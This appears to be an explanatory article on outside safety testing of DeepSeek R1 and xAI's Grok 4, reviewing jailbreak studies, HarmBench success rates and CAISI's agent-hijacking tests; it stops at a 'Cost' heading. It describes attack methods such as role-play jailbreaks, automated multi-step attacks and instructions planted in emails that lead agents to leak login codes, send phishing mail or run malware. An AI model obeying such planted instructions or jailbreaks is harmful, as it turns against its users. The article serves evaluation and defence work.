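# Testing AI models after release when no outsider tested them before: DeepSeek, Grok 4 and what followed

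## What is a post-release evaluation, and which models had no known outside test before release?

A post-release evaluation is a safety test that outsiders run on an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its release to the public. The models discussed here are large language models, which write text or computer code in response to requests. The outsiders may work for a security firm, a government or a university, but not for the model's developer. They test, for example, whether the model will help a user plan a crime, or whether a stranger can take control of it while it works for somebody else.

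External pre-deployment testing is the same kind of work done before launch, and it needs the developer's cooperation because nobody else has the model yet. Two prominent models of 2025 came out with no public record of such testing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January, and xAI, which Elon Musk runs, released Grok 4 on 9 July. Both scored level with leading models of the day on tests of science, mathematics and coding.

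### How a model reaches the public

Most people use a model through an app or a website, typing into a chat window while the model runs on the developer's computers. Programmers use an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets their own software send requests to the model. Companies that want a chatbot on their site often rent one this way. A developer can also make a model "open-weight" by publishing its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with powerful enough hardware can then download the model and run it beyond the developer's control.

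DeepSeek's release note (DeepSeek, 2025) made R1 available on the same day through its website, its API and downloadable weights, under the MIT License, which permits commercial use. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it had made by training existing open models on R1's answers. xAI offered Grok 4 only through its apps and its API. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, access cost $30 a month, or $300 for a heavier version, and API customers paid $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for the same amount.

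Those prices help explain why post-release evaluations are so common. A tester who collects a thousand answers of two thousand tokens each pays about $4 to DeepSeek or $30 to xAI, plus a smaller charge for the questions, and doesn't need an invitation from either company.

The route also determines what the tester is testing. A tester who uses an app or an API tests the model together with the developer's safeguards, which include refusal training, filters that block certain requests, and monitoring of users. The developer can change any of these overnight. Downloaded weights don't change unless whoever holds them trains them further, but they come without the developer's filters and monitoring. DeepSeek's researchers drew this distinction in a revised version of their technical paper, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They rated the model's own safety as moderate, about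 level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and higher when a "risk control system" works alongside the model. They also acknowledged that further training of a public model could damage its protections.

### Model cards, and outside testing where it happens

A model card, also called a system card, is the developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, traces the custom partly to a White House meeting in July 2023, where several leading companies committed to publish a report for every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art. xAI did not publicly join them, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included promises to disclose a model's capabilities and inappropriate uses, and to be transparent about risk assessments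 and their outcomes.

A model card mostly reports the developer's own work on tests the developer chose, so it is not an outside test. A company can publish a long card without giving any outsider access to the model.

In external pre-deployment testing, the developer usually gives an outside group access to a nearly finished version of the model some days or weeks before launch. Sometimes the developer switches off part of the safeguards so that the group can see what the model would do for someone who got past them. The group runs its own tests and reports to the developer, which may fix some of the problems and normally keeps the decision to launch. Later, one of them usually publishes a summary. The American and British government institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 this way in late 2024. Among other things, they measured how much each model could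 help with biology and cyberattacks, and they published their results, which gives readers a public record of who tested each model, roughly when, and for what.

### The testers' vocabulary

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys a model places before the user's messages. An online shop might use one to keep its chatbot to orders and returns. Developers can also include safety rules, which may lead the model to refuse a request it would otherwise grant. In R1's model card, DeepSeek recommends leaving out the system prompt and putting every instruction in the user's message.

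A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to build a weapon, but explain it when someone puts the same question in a short story.

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. For example, a bank might pay people to try to get its chatbot to reveal a customer's balance, so that it can fix the weakness before a thief finds it. Jailbreaks are one of the methods red teams use.

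The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that get the harmful result. If a tester sends 50 jailbreaks and 10 of them draw out a harmful answer, the rate is 20%. Often another AI model judges whether an attack succeeded. Reports also use the term differently. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published after the launch, uses "answer rate" for the share of harmful requests that Grok 4 answered, with or without a jailbreak, and "attack success rate" only for hijacking.

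An agent is a model with tools that let it do things like send email, run code or search files. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one of the messages might contain instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. A model that refuses every criminal request from its own user can still be hijacked.

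### What DeepSeek published with R1

The release note of 20 January covers benchmark scores, the licence, the six smaller models and prices, but contains nothing on safety.

The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the technical paper released with the model, contains a little more. It mentions the model's safety in two places. Guo and colleagues describe a late stage of reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards whatever scores well. Part of this stage aimed at "harmlessness", and for that part they scored the whole response, including the reasoning that R1 writes out before its final answer. They did not describe the data behind those scores.

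The other mention is an aside about a disappointing result. On a test of short factual questions in Chinese, R1 scored 63.7%, while V3, the earlier DeepSeek model from the same base, scored 68.0%. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to R1 refusing certain queries after "safety RL" (reinforcement learning), and estimated that it would have scored above 70% without that training. So R1 did receive safety training, but the researchers did not say which queries it refused, and refusing to answer a factual question is poor evidence that a model will refuse to help with a weapon.

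The rest of the paper is about the model's abilities. The main results table covers twenty benchmarks in English, Chinese, coding and mathematics, none of which measures safety. The closing list of limitations covers weaknesses such as mixing languages, sensitivity to prompt wording and modest progress in software engineering. The paper names no outside tester. DeepSeek therefore released R1 with a mention of safety training but no public record of a safety test by anyone inside or outside the company.

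The revised paper gives details of R1's harmlessness training that the January version lacked, including a set of 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". R1 must have gone through that training before its release, so DeepSeek had done much more safety work by January 2025 than its documents showed at the time. For that reason, "no public record" is more accurate than "no test". The revision also has an ethics and safety statement, in which the researchers acknowledge that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and a safety report based on public benchmarks and DeepSeek's own. The statement gives no date for these tests and names no outside group that took part. Whether DeepSeek ran any of them before 20 January remains unknown.

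### What xAI published with Grok 4

Musk and several xAI researchers presented Grok 4 in a late-evening livestream. Axios, in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, reported that they spent the hour on demonstrations, including an advanced mathematics problem, an image of two black holes and a forecast of the baseball World Series, and that users could access the model immediately. xAI supplied benchmark scores but no model card, and the software developer Willison (2025) pointed out the missing card on his blog the next day. The education company DeepLearning.AI also noted that xAI had withheld the model's architectural details, training methods and training data.

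A week after the launch, xAI had still not published a card. Nolan asked the company whether one existed or would appear, and got no answer. The nearest thing to a company position came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI on safety. On X, he rejected the claim that xAI had done no safety testing and wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals", which test whether a model has skills that could do serious harm. He did not say which tests were run, who ran them or what they found.

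Samuel Marks, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, called the launch of Grok 4 "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, complained that there was no system card and no information about any safety evaluation. Al-Sibai quotes both men at length in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Both worked for competitors, as Barak said himself, and emotions were high because an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X days before.

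Marks wrote that xAI had launched Grok 4 without any documentation of its safety testing, which was true and which any reader could check. He also wrote that Google and OpenAI, whatever their own lapses, at least do something to assess safety before deployment and document what they find, and that xAI does not. He was right about the documentation. But nobody outside the company could know that xAI had tested nothing, and that claim contradicted an adviser who was in a position to know. Al-Sibai concluded that it was impossible to say whether xAI had tested the model beforehand.

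Barak listed DeepSeek among the developers that customarily publish model cards. R1 did have a card, but the paper released with the model contained no safety results, so on this point R1 and Grok 4 were more alike at launch than his remark implied.

xAI did publish a card for Grok 4 later. It bears the date 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch, and it contains a loose end. In support of a claim that Grok 4's ability to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish remains below that of a human professional, xAI cites "third-party testing", without naming the third party or giving a date. An outside group may therefore have tested Grok 4's hacking skills before 9 July. It may equally have bought access in late July like any other customer. There is no public record of outside testing before release, and it would be a mistake to call the model untested. (xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card*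 (2025), from September, is clearer about timing: the company states there that it evaluated that model before release.)

### Who does the testing afterwards

Security companies often publish quickly. Promptfoo's *Grok 4 Security Report*, a red-teaming study by a firm that makes tools for testing AI systems, is dated July 2025, the month the model launched. Firms like this sell tests or protection to businesses that are deciding whether to use a model, so they have reason both to test thoroughly and to make the results sound alarming.

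Government institutes that test models both before and after release include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was the American partner in the 2024 tests of Claude and o1, and in 2025 it evaluated DeepSeek's models after their release. UK AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which xAI used for the hacking tests in its August card.

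The rest are non-profit and academic researchers, ranging from university groups with peer-reviewed methods to individual enthusiasts. One of the early tests of Grok 4 came from an anonymous poster on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. These researchers also built many of the shared testing tools, including AgentDojo, the test environment in which xAI measured hijacking.

These groups overlap. Robust Intelligence, a security company owned by Cisco, tested R1 with the University of Pennsylvania. Hendrycks runs a non-profit and advises xAI. He also co-wrote AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out malicious tasks, which xAI used in its August card. Other testers, such as Microsoft, fit none of the groups. Microsoft sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, and its *grok 4* listing there includes a warning to customers that draws on Microsoft's own safety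 evaluation of the model.

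## What did security companies find in DeepSeek R1 in early 2025?

The first public results came on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, when Kela, a company that tracks cybercrime, called the model "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that Kela's researchers had jailbroken R1 in a wide range of scenarios, sometimes by asking it to play an evil character who ignores the rules. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, several firms found around the same time that old jailbreak methods other developers had already dealt with still worked on R1.

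On 31 January 2025, a team from Robust Intelligence (Cisco's security subsidiary) and the University of Pennsylvania reported an attack success rate of 100% against R1, a result that made headlines. Developers have since replaced R1 and every model the testers compared it with, so the rates below don't show how those developers' current models would perform.

### Fifty requests from HarmBench

The team took its test material from *HarmBench* (2024), a public collection of harmful requests with a standard way of scoring answers, so that researchers can compare results. The first run tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), the collection includes both bare requests and requests set in a realistic story or personal situation, which succeed more often. An AI classifier trained to approximate human judgement decides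 whether an answer counts as harmful.

HarmBench has 400 requests in seven areas, which SecurityWeek lists as cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. The requests vary a lot in seriousness. One that Gizmodo cites, for a script to talk a particular person into a conspiracy theory, counts as much in the success rate as one about a chemical weapon.

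Cisco drew 50 of the 400 requests at random. These were harmful requests, and software generated the tricks, though *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) described them as trick questions. The team's algorithm looked for a jailbreak for each request, and the success rate was the percentage of requests for which it found one. A model could refuse several attempts at a request and still fail on it. The team did not report how many attempts each request took.

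The researchers ran every model at temperature 0. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. The software divides those scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so unlikely tokens turn up more often at a high temperature. As the temperature approaches 0, the top-scoring token takes all the probability, and the model gives more or less the same answer every time. Cisco wanted results that others could reproduce, and called this "the most conservative setting". ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* took that to mean that each model was applying its safety rules as strictly as possible, but temperature only controls randomness. A model that is slightly more likely to comply than to refuse will comply every time at temperature 0.

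Software then checked the answers for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. Cisco reported that R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to all 50 requests, meaning it went along with them. The team did not report whether the answers were accurate or would have helped a criminal. It also didn't say whether it had used DeepSeek's API or downloaded the weights, so it's unclear whether any of DeepSeek's filters were in place. The assessment cost less than $50.

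| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 |

ITPro gives Claude's rate as 26%, the same as o1-preview's, but this must be a mistake. SecurityWeek reported that the models other than R1 and o1 ranged from 36% to 96%. ITPro's own breakdown also works out to 36%, since Claude complied with 87.5% of the cybercrime requests (7 of 8) and about 26% of the rest (11 of 42), or 18 of 50 in total.

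Cisco wrote that the other leading models showed "at least partial resistance", and in its text it contrasted R1 with o1. Llama resisted only two requests. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, noted how close Llama came to R1's score, and a reader commenting under Cisco's post complained that GPT-4o hadn't done much better. R1 had the worst score, but half the models tested failed on more than four requests in five.

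### Did cheap training weaken R1's safety?

Cisco's researchers suggested that DeepSeek's "cost-efficient training methods" may have compromised R1's safety mechanisms. They named three methods: reinforcement learning, having the model evaluate its own written-out reasoning, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. ITPro pointed out that no direct evidence linked the methods to the result.

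The part about distillation doesn't survive Cisco's own description, in which DeepSeek used distillation to make models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters out of the 671-billion-parameter original. That could have affected the small models, but not the original. (OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's output. If true, that would be distillation of a different kind, and nobody has shown that it weakened R1's refusals.)

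It is hard to attribute R1's vulnerability to reasoning in general, because o1-preview also works through a problem at length before it answers, and it had the lowest attack success rate in the test. *Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models*, a later comparison by another security company, Protect AI, put R1's attack success rate at 2.6 times that of OpenAI's o4-mini, also a reasoning model. The filters around OpenAI's models may account for some of their advantage, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training.

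Llama 3.1 405B is a conventional model without a reasoning stage, and Meta was not short of money to train it, yet it failed 48 of the 50 requests. R1's failure on all 50 is therefore not in itself evidence that something unusual in its training was responsible. Llama's 96% failure rate doesn't rule out that explanation either, because two models can fail the same test for different reasons. When failure rates are close to 100%, the test also can't show whether one model is much weaker than another.

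A better test would compare DeepSeek's model before and after the reasoning training, under the same attacks. Cisco did not include V3, which shares R1's base. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, did. They took three pairs of models, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one, and ran 35 attack variants on all six with an automated testing kit that also judged the answers. The DeepSeek pair came out like this:

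| Type of attack | V3 (ordinary) | R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated multi-step jailbreak | 3.7% | 81.5% |
| Text added to the end of a request | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| Instructions meant to override earlier ones | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Output that can hijack a terminal | 59.2% | 55.2% |
| Requests for malware | 89.5% | 64.2% |
| Malicious web-page code | 37.2% | 0.0% |
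| All 35 variants | 39.1% | 34.9% |

On average, R1 was a little safer than V3. The average obscures most of the differences between the models, because nearly half of the 35 variants were role-play jailbreaks, on which they scored the same. R1 was better at refusing requests that look malicious, such as those for malware, but far worse at resisting the automated multi-step attack.

Cisco's team described the multi-step attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, as its own earlier research and said its work on R1 went further. The reasoning training may well have weakened R1 against roughly the kind of attack that Cisco used. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single attack variant and the percentages are consistent with only 27 attempts on each model, with 1 success on V3 and 22 on R1.

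The reasoning model from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, also did much worse than its ordinary counterpart on the multi-step attack, failing 81.5% of the time against 40.7%. Among the Llama models, NVIDIA's reasoning version did better, failing 25.9% of the time against 48.1% for Meta's ordinary one. (Galinkin works for NVIDIA.) Krishna and colleagues inferred that NVIDIA's model had some defence that the other two lacked. If so, reasoning training can make a model more vulnerable to automated attacks, but a developer can avoid this.

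These results don't show whether cheap training made R1 less safe. V3 and R1 both come from DeepSeek, and a fair test would need an expensive model trained in the same way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also disputed that R1 was unusually cheap. In Schneider's interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025), he argued that R1 fit an existing trend, in which the cost of a given quality of model had been falling roughly fourfold a year. One reader commenting on Cisco's post proposed a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek put little or no emphasis on safety. The 106,000 safety prompts in the revised R1 paper show that DeepSeek put some emphasis on it, but the company could still have done much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to compare.

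### Why other testers reported lower rates

Enkrypt AI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, published its *Red Teaming Report on LLM DeepSeek R1* (2025) in the same month as Cisco's findings. In the report, 45% of the harmful-content tests succeeded. The testers hid the request inside a story or used a template that adjusted to the model's replies. In separate tests, 78% of attempts to get malicious code succeeded, as did 6.68% of attempts to get insulting or obscene language. Cisco's 100% is the share of requests for which its algorithm found any way through, while Enkrypt AI's 45% is the share of tests that succeeded, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

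The most widely repeated claim was a ratio, which Enkrypt AI put in the title of an article a month later, *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025). The ratio compares R1 with OpenAI's o1 and comes only from the harmful-content tests. R1's rate of 45% implies a rate of about 4% for o1. The ratio was 6 against Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which implies a rate of 7 or 8%, and 2.5 against GPT-4o, which implies 18%. The figure of 11 therefore reflects how rarely o1 produced harmful content as much as how often R1 did, and the 2.5 ratio would have been more relevant to a company choosing between R1 and GPT-4o.

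Some of the other headline findings are weaker than they first appear. Enkrypt AI rated R1's bias as high because 83% of its bias attacks succeeded, but it also found R1 about as biased as GPT-4o and o1. It reported that 13% of attacks in its "CBRN" test worked. CBRN normally refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the queries in this test covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The company published no sample sizes for either test, so a reader can't tell whether 13% means two answers out of 15 or 130 out of 1,000.

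The academic comparison from those weeks is better documented and found a much lower rate of unsafe answers from R1. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, ran the same 1,260 unsafe prompts on R1 and on a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini. They generated the prompts automatically, three for each combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five styles of persuasion. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). R1 gave unsafe answers most often to prompts that used role-play or technical language, and to prompts about financial and property crime. The researchers also found that R1's unsafe answers were more detailed and more clearly unsafe than o3-mini's, many of which were borderline.

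The two models were tested under different conditions. The "R1" tested was the 70-billion-parameter version, one of the six smaller models released with R1, because the full model was too big for the team's computers. The researchers ran it on their own server, without a DeepSeek filter. They used o3-mini through OpenAI's API, where a filter rejected 565 of the 1,260 prompts (44.8%), apparently before they reached the model, and the researchers counted those as safe. Of the 695 that got through, o3-mini answered about 2% unsafely. The filter therefore doesn't fully explain OpenAI's advantage, although it probably stopped some of the worst prompts.

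Another AI model, GPT-3.5, sorted the answers, and the researchers checked by hand those it marked unsafe or uncertain. They did not check the answers it marked safe, so both counts could be too low. Before any checking by hand, 161 of R1's answers were marked unsafe, compared with 79 of GPT-4o's on the same prompts in the researchers' earlier work. R1's figure is about twice as high, which isn't far from Enkrypt AI's ratio of 2.5.

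Arrieta and colleagues were also members of OpenAI's early-access programme for safety testing. They began testing o3-mini on 21 January, before its public release, and started on R1 with the same prompts a week later, eight days after its release. The difference between the models is not evidence of what outside testing achieves, because OpenAI had built its filter before they began.

Adversa AI, a red-teaming company, ran the smallest test. Its *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (4 February 2025) reports four known types of jailbreak tried on seven models. In its results table, all four worked on R1, on Kimi 1.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and on an experimental Gemini model from Google. Three worked on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max, and none worked on o1, o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The article's text disagrees with the table in places. For example, the text says one attack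 succeeded on two models, both Chinese, but the table shows it succeeding on four.

Adversa AI suggested that new Chinese reasoning models might not have had the same safety refinement as American ones, which fits most of its results. But Google's model was also in the bottom tier, which Adversa AI put down to its still being in development. All four attacks worked on R1, but each was tried with one illegal request, so the result shows that R1 was easy to jailbreak but not how easy. Tangermann reports a broader view from Adversa AI's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, who said that every model can be broken and only the effort varies.

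The results of several of these studies may depend on which version of R1 the company tested. In *DeepSeek-R1 LLM Security Testing*, the security vendor PointGuard AI reported very high failure rates for malware and jailbreaks, but cautioned that it had used one version of R1 and that results could differ by version and platform.

### Anthropic's questions about biological weapons

The most alarming claim came from Anthropic, a competitor. In his interview with Schneider, published on 5 February, Amodei said Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's model would produce information about biological weapons that people cannot easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said it did worse than basically any model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think today's models were literally dangerous in this way, but he thought they might be later that year or the next.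 Much of the interview was about limiting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy he favoured that would also have held back a rival.

Anthropic's written claims are milder. In a submission to the White House on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) stated that R1 had answered "most" questions about biological weaponisation, even when the wording made the malicious intent clear, but had not shown direct capabilities relevant to national security.

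Refusal counts became available only in September, and they were for a later model, R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of May 2025. In *Questions for the Record*, written answers to a congressional committee, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy Jack Clark (2025) reported that R1-0528 had refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions that specialists had rated as concerning. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, about half, although the congresswoman who asked had assumed that Claude consistently refuses such requests. Of the original R1, Clark said only that it "rarely refused".

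Anthropic's claim is plausible because every other tester also found R1 unusually willing to answer harmful requests, and because Anthropic weakened its case for alarm by admitting that the model added no materially new risk. But nobody outside Anthropic could check the questions or the scoring.

### What DeepSeek replied

DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Dyos asked for comment on the Cisco study, and none of the testers reported an answer from the company. It did fix at least one flaw reported to it privately, after researchers notified it that they had extracted the chatbot's hidden system prompt, according to SecurityWeek. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translated Chinese commentators' replies to Amodei's remarks. One blogger, who was not speaking for DeepSeek, agreed that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it as cover for American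 technological dominance.

The nearest thing to an answer was the ethics and safety statement that DeepSeek's researchers added to the revised R1 paper.

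## What did the US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek find?

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones and concluded that DeepSeek was behind on performance, cost and security. In the security tests, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

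These figures appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the press release for a much longer report. In the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, describes the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The security results are strong evidence of a weakness in DeepSeek's models, but the results on cost, politics and popularity are more mixed than the release makes them look.

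### What CAISI compared

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek because President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to research and publish evaluations of leading models from China. NIST says the centre's other tasks include assessing how widely people use foreign AI systems and whether those systems contain security flaws or "malign foreign influence".

CAISI tested DeepSeek's original R1, the May update R1-0528, and V3.1, a general model released in August. The tests did not cover V3.2, which came out the same week as the report (Tom's Hardware, 2025). The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, its smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, its open-weight model gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

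CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and political content.

According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' APIs. The DeepSeek results therefore describe the model that anyone can download, without any filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. Ticong makes no exception for the American models, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4. CAISI must have tested those three through systems their developers control, where filters may have been running. OpenAI's filter had a large effect when Arrieta and colleagues tested o3-mini.

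That matters for judging whether DeepSeek trains its models less carefully than OpenAI does, because a filter could account for some of the difference. It matters less to a company choosing between downloading DeepSeek's model and renting OpenAI's, since only OpenAI's would come with the filter.

The models behind each figure also vary:

| Comparison | DeepSeek model | American model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
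| Performance | V3.1 | The best one tested | American model ahead on almost every benchmark |
| Cost | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini 35% cheaper on average |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 | "U.S. frontier models" | R1-0528 agents 12 times as likely to obey the attacker |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 | "U.S. reference models" | 94% against 8% |
| Party narratives | "DeepSeek models" | "U.S. reference models" | Four times as many from DeepSeek |

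The phrases in quotation marks are NIST's, and the press release doesn't name the models they cover. "Frontier" usually means the most advanced models, which would suggest that the hijacking comparison used GPT-5 and Opus 4, but NIST's summary doesn't confirm this.

V3.1 was DeepSeek's most capable model, but CAISI found it less secure than R1-0528, the company's most secure model and the one in the headlines. A developer who chose V3.1 for its coding ability would therefore get a less secure model than the headlines described.

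### How the hijacking test worked

CAISI had explained its approach eight months earlier in a technical blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). The post builds on AgentDojo, the test environment that xAI later used for Grok 4. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, developed AgentDojo, which simulates four settings where someone might use an agent: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. Each setting has simulated tools, so an agent can carry out tasks without affecting real people.

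In each test, the tester gives the agent an ordinary job, such as finding something in a user's email. While doing it, the agent reads a message, file or web page in which the tester has planted instructions for a second, harmful job. If the agent completes the second job, the tester counts the hijack as successful.

CAISI thought the harmful jobs in the original AgentDojo left out some serious risks, so it added three new kinds. In one, the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted source, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. In another, it sends large amounts of the user's data to a stranger. In the third, it sends phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link, to everyone the user is due to meet.

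The September results describe much the same harms as the January test. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent out users' login credentials. CAISI probably used the January test or a version closely based on it.

### How large the hijacking gap was

NIST gives only the ratio of 12, but news coverage of the report includes some of the rates. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that agents on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

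The rates behind this ratio are high enough to matter, since an agent that gives away login codes in more than a third of tests isn't safe to leave alone with an inbox. R1-0528 can't have obeyed the attacker more than 100% of the time, so if 12 is the ratio between the two average rates, the American models' average was at most about 8%.

Even a 4% success rate is not very safe, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. The true figure is probably lower, because some tasks fail repeatedly. In January, CAISI had tried five harmful tasks 25 times each on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%.

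The same experiments suggest caution about the comparison. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo hijacked Claude 11% of the time. CAISI staff and colleagues from UK AISI then designed new attacks specifically for Claude, using some of the user tasks, and tested them on held-out tasks. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The model was the same in both cases, so the lower rate mostly reflected resistance to known attacks.

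NIST doesn't say whether CAISI designed attacks for each model in the DeepSeek evaluation or used one set for all of them. If it used one set, the American models may owe some of their lead to training against well-known attacks, in which case they would be less secure than the ratio suggests. DeepSeek's models would be no more secure, because they would still have failed against attacks that their competitors had learned to resist, and ordinary criminals are most likely to use known attacks.

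### How the jailbreak test worked

CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to requests with an obviously harmful purpose and sent them to the models. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, and the American reference models responded to 8%.

Ticong gives ranges instead of averages. DeepSeek's models produced detailed answers on subjects such as phishing and malware in 95 to 100% of tests, while American models complied in 5 to 12%. DeepSeek's range starts slightly above NIST's 94%, so the two sources probably group the results differently, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

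The result is in one respect worse for DeepSeek than Cisco's 100% in January. Cisco's software could keep trying until something worked, while CAISI used a technique already in circulation, which takes much less skill or patience. CAISI also tested the newer model, R1-0528, so the May update had not fixed the problem.

A familiar jailbreak's 8% success rate against the American models is weak evidence of how they would do against an automated search, because developers can train a model to recognise a published jailbreak or have a filter block it. Cisco's automated search also defeated the older GPT-4o on most requests, though GPT-5 and Opus 4 are newer and may well be tougher.

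NIST's summary also leaves out how often R1-0528 answered the same requests without a jailbreak, so a reader can't tell whether the jailbreak overcame the model's refusals or the model would have refused few of the requests anyway. R1-0528 refused few of Anthropic's biology questions, which hints at the second explanation, although those were specialist questions and not openly malicious requests.

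### Performance

The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. NIST says the American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in those two areas, while Daily Security Review gives a range of 20% to 80% more.

Two of the benchmarks illustrate these percentages. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix real past faults in open-source software. According to Ticong, V3.1 fixed 55% of them and the American models fixed 63 to 67%. The best American result is 12 percentage points higher, which means 22% more tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, which is 85% higher.

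When CAISI checked its Cybench test records for unintended solutions, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. GPT-5 made at least 40 attempts, so these cases could have added at most 7.5 points to its score, and the 34-point gap would remain large without them.

iHLS, a security news site, reports that DeepSeek and the American models performed similarly on science and general knowledge, and that the American models had a slight lead in mathematics. Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" is fair for hacking, but not for those subjects. Daily Security Review noted that CAISI's researchers described their findings in the full report as preliminary and limited to the areas they tested, a caveat missing from the press release.

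CAISI's scores also differed from those developers had published for their own models, especially on software engineering, where developers tended to report higher scores. The researchers attributed this to chance and to differences in how each tester sets up the agent, how much text it may use, and which tools it has. A difference of a few points between two testers' scores may therefore not mean much, but a 34-point gap on the same tester's benchmark does.

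V3.1's low hacking score suggests it would be less useful to a company that wants to check its own defences. The score is also mildly reassuring to anyone worried about criminals, because a model that agrees to help with nearly everything does less damage if its help isn't very good.

### Cost

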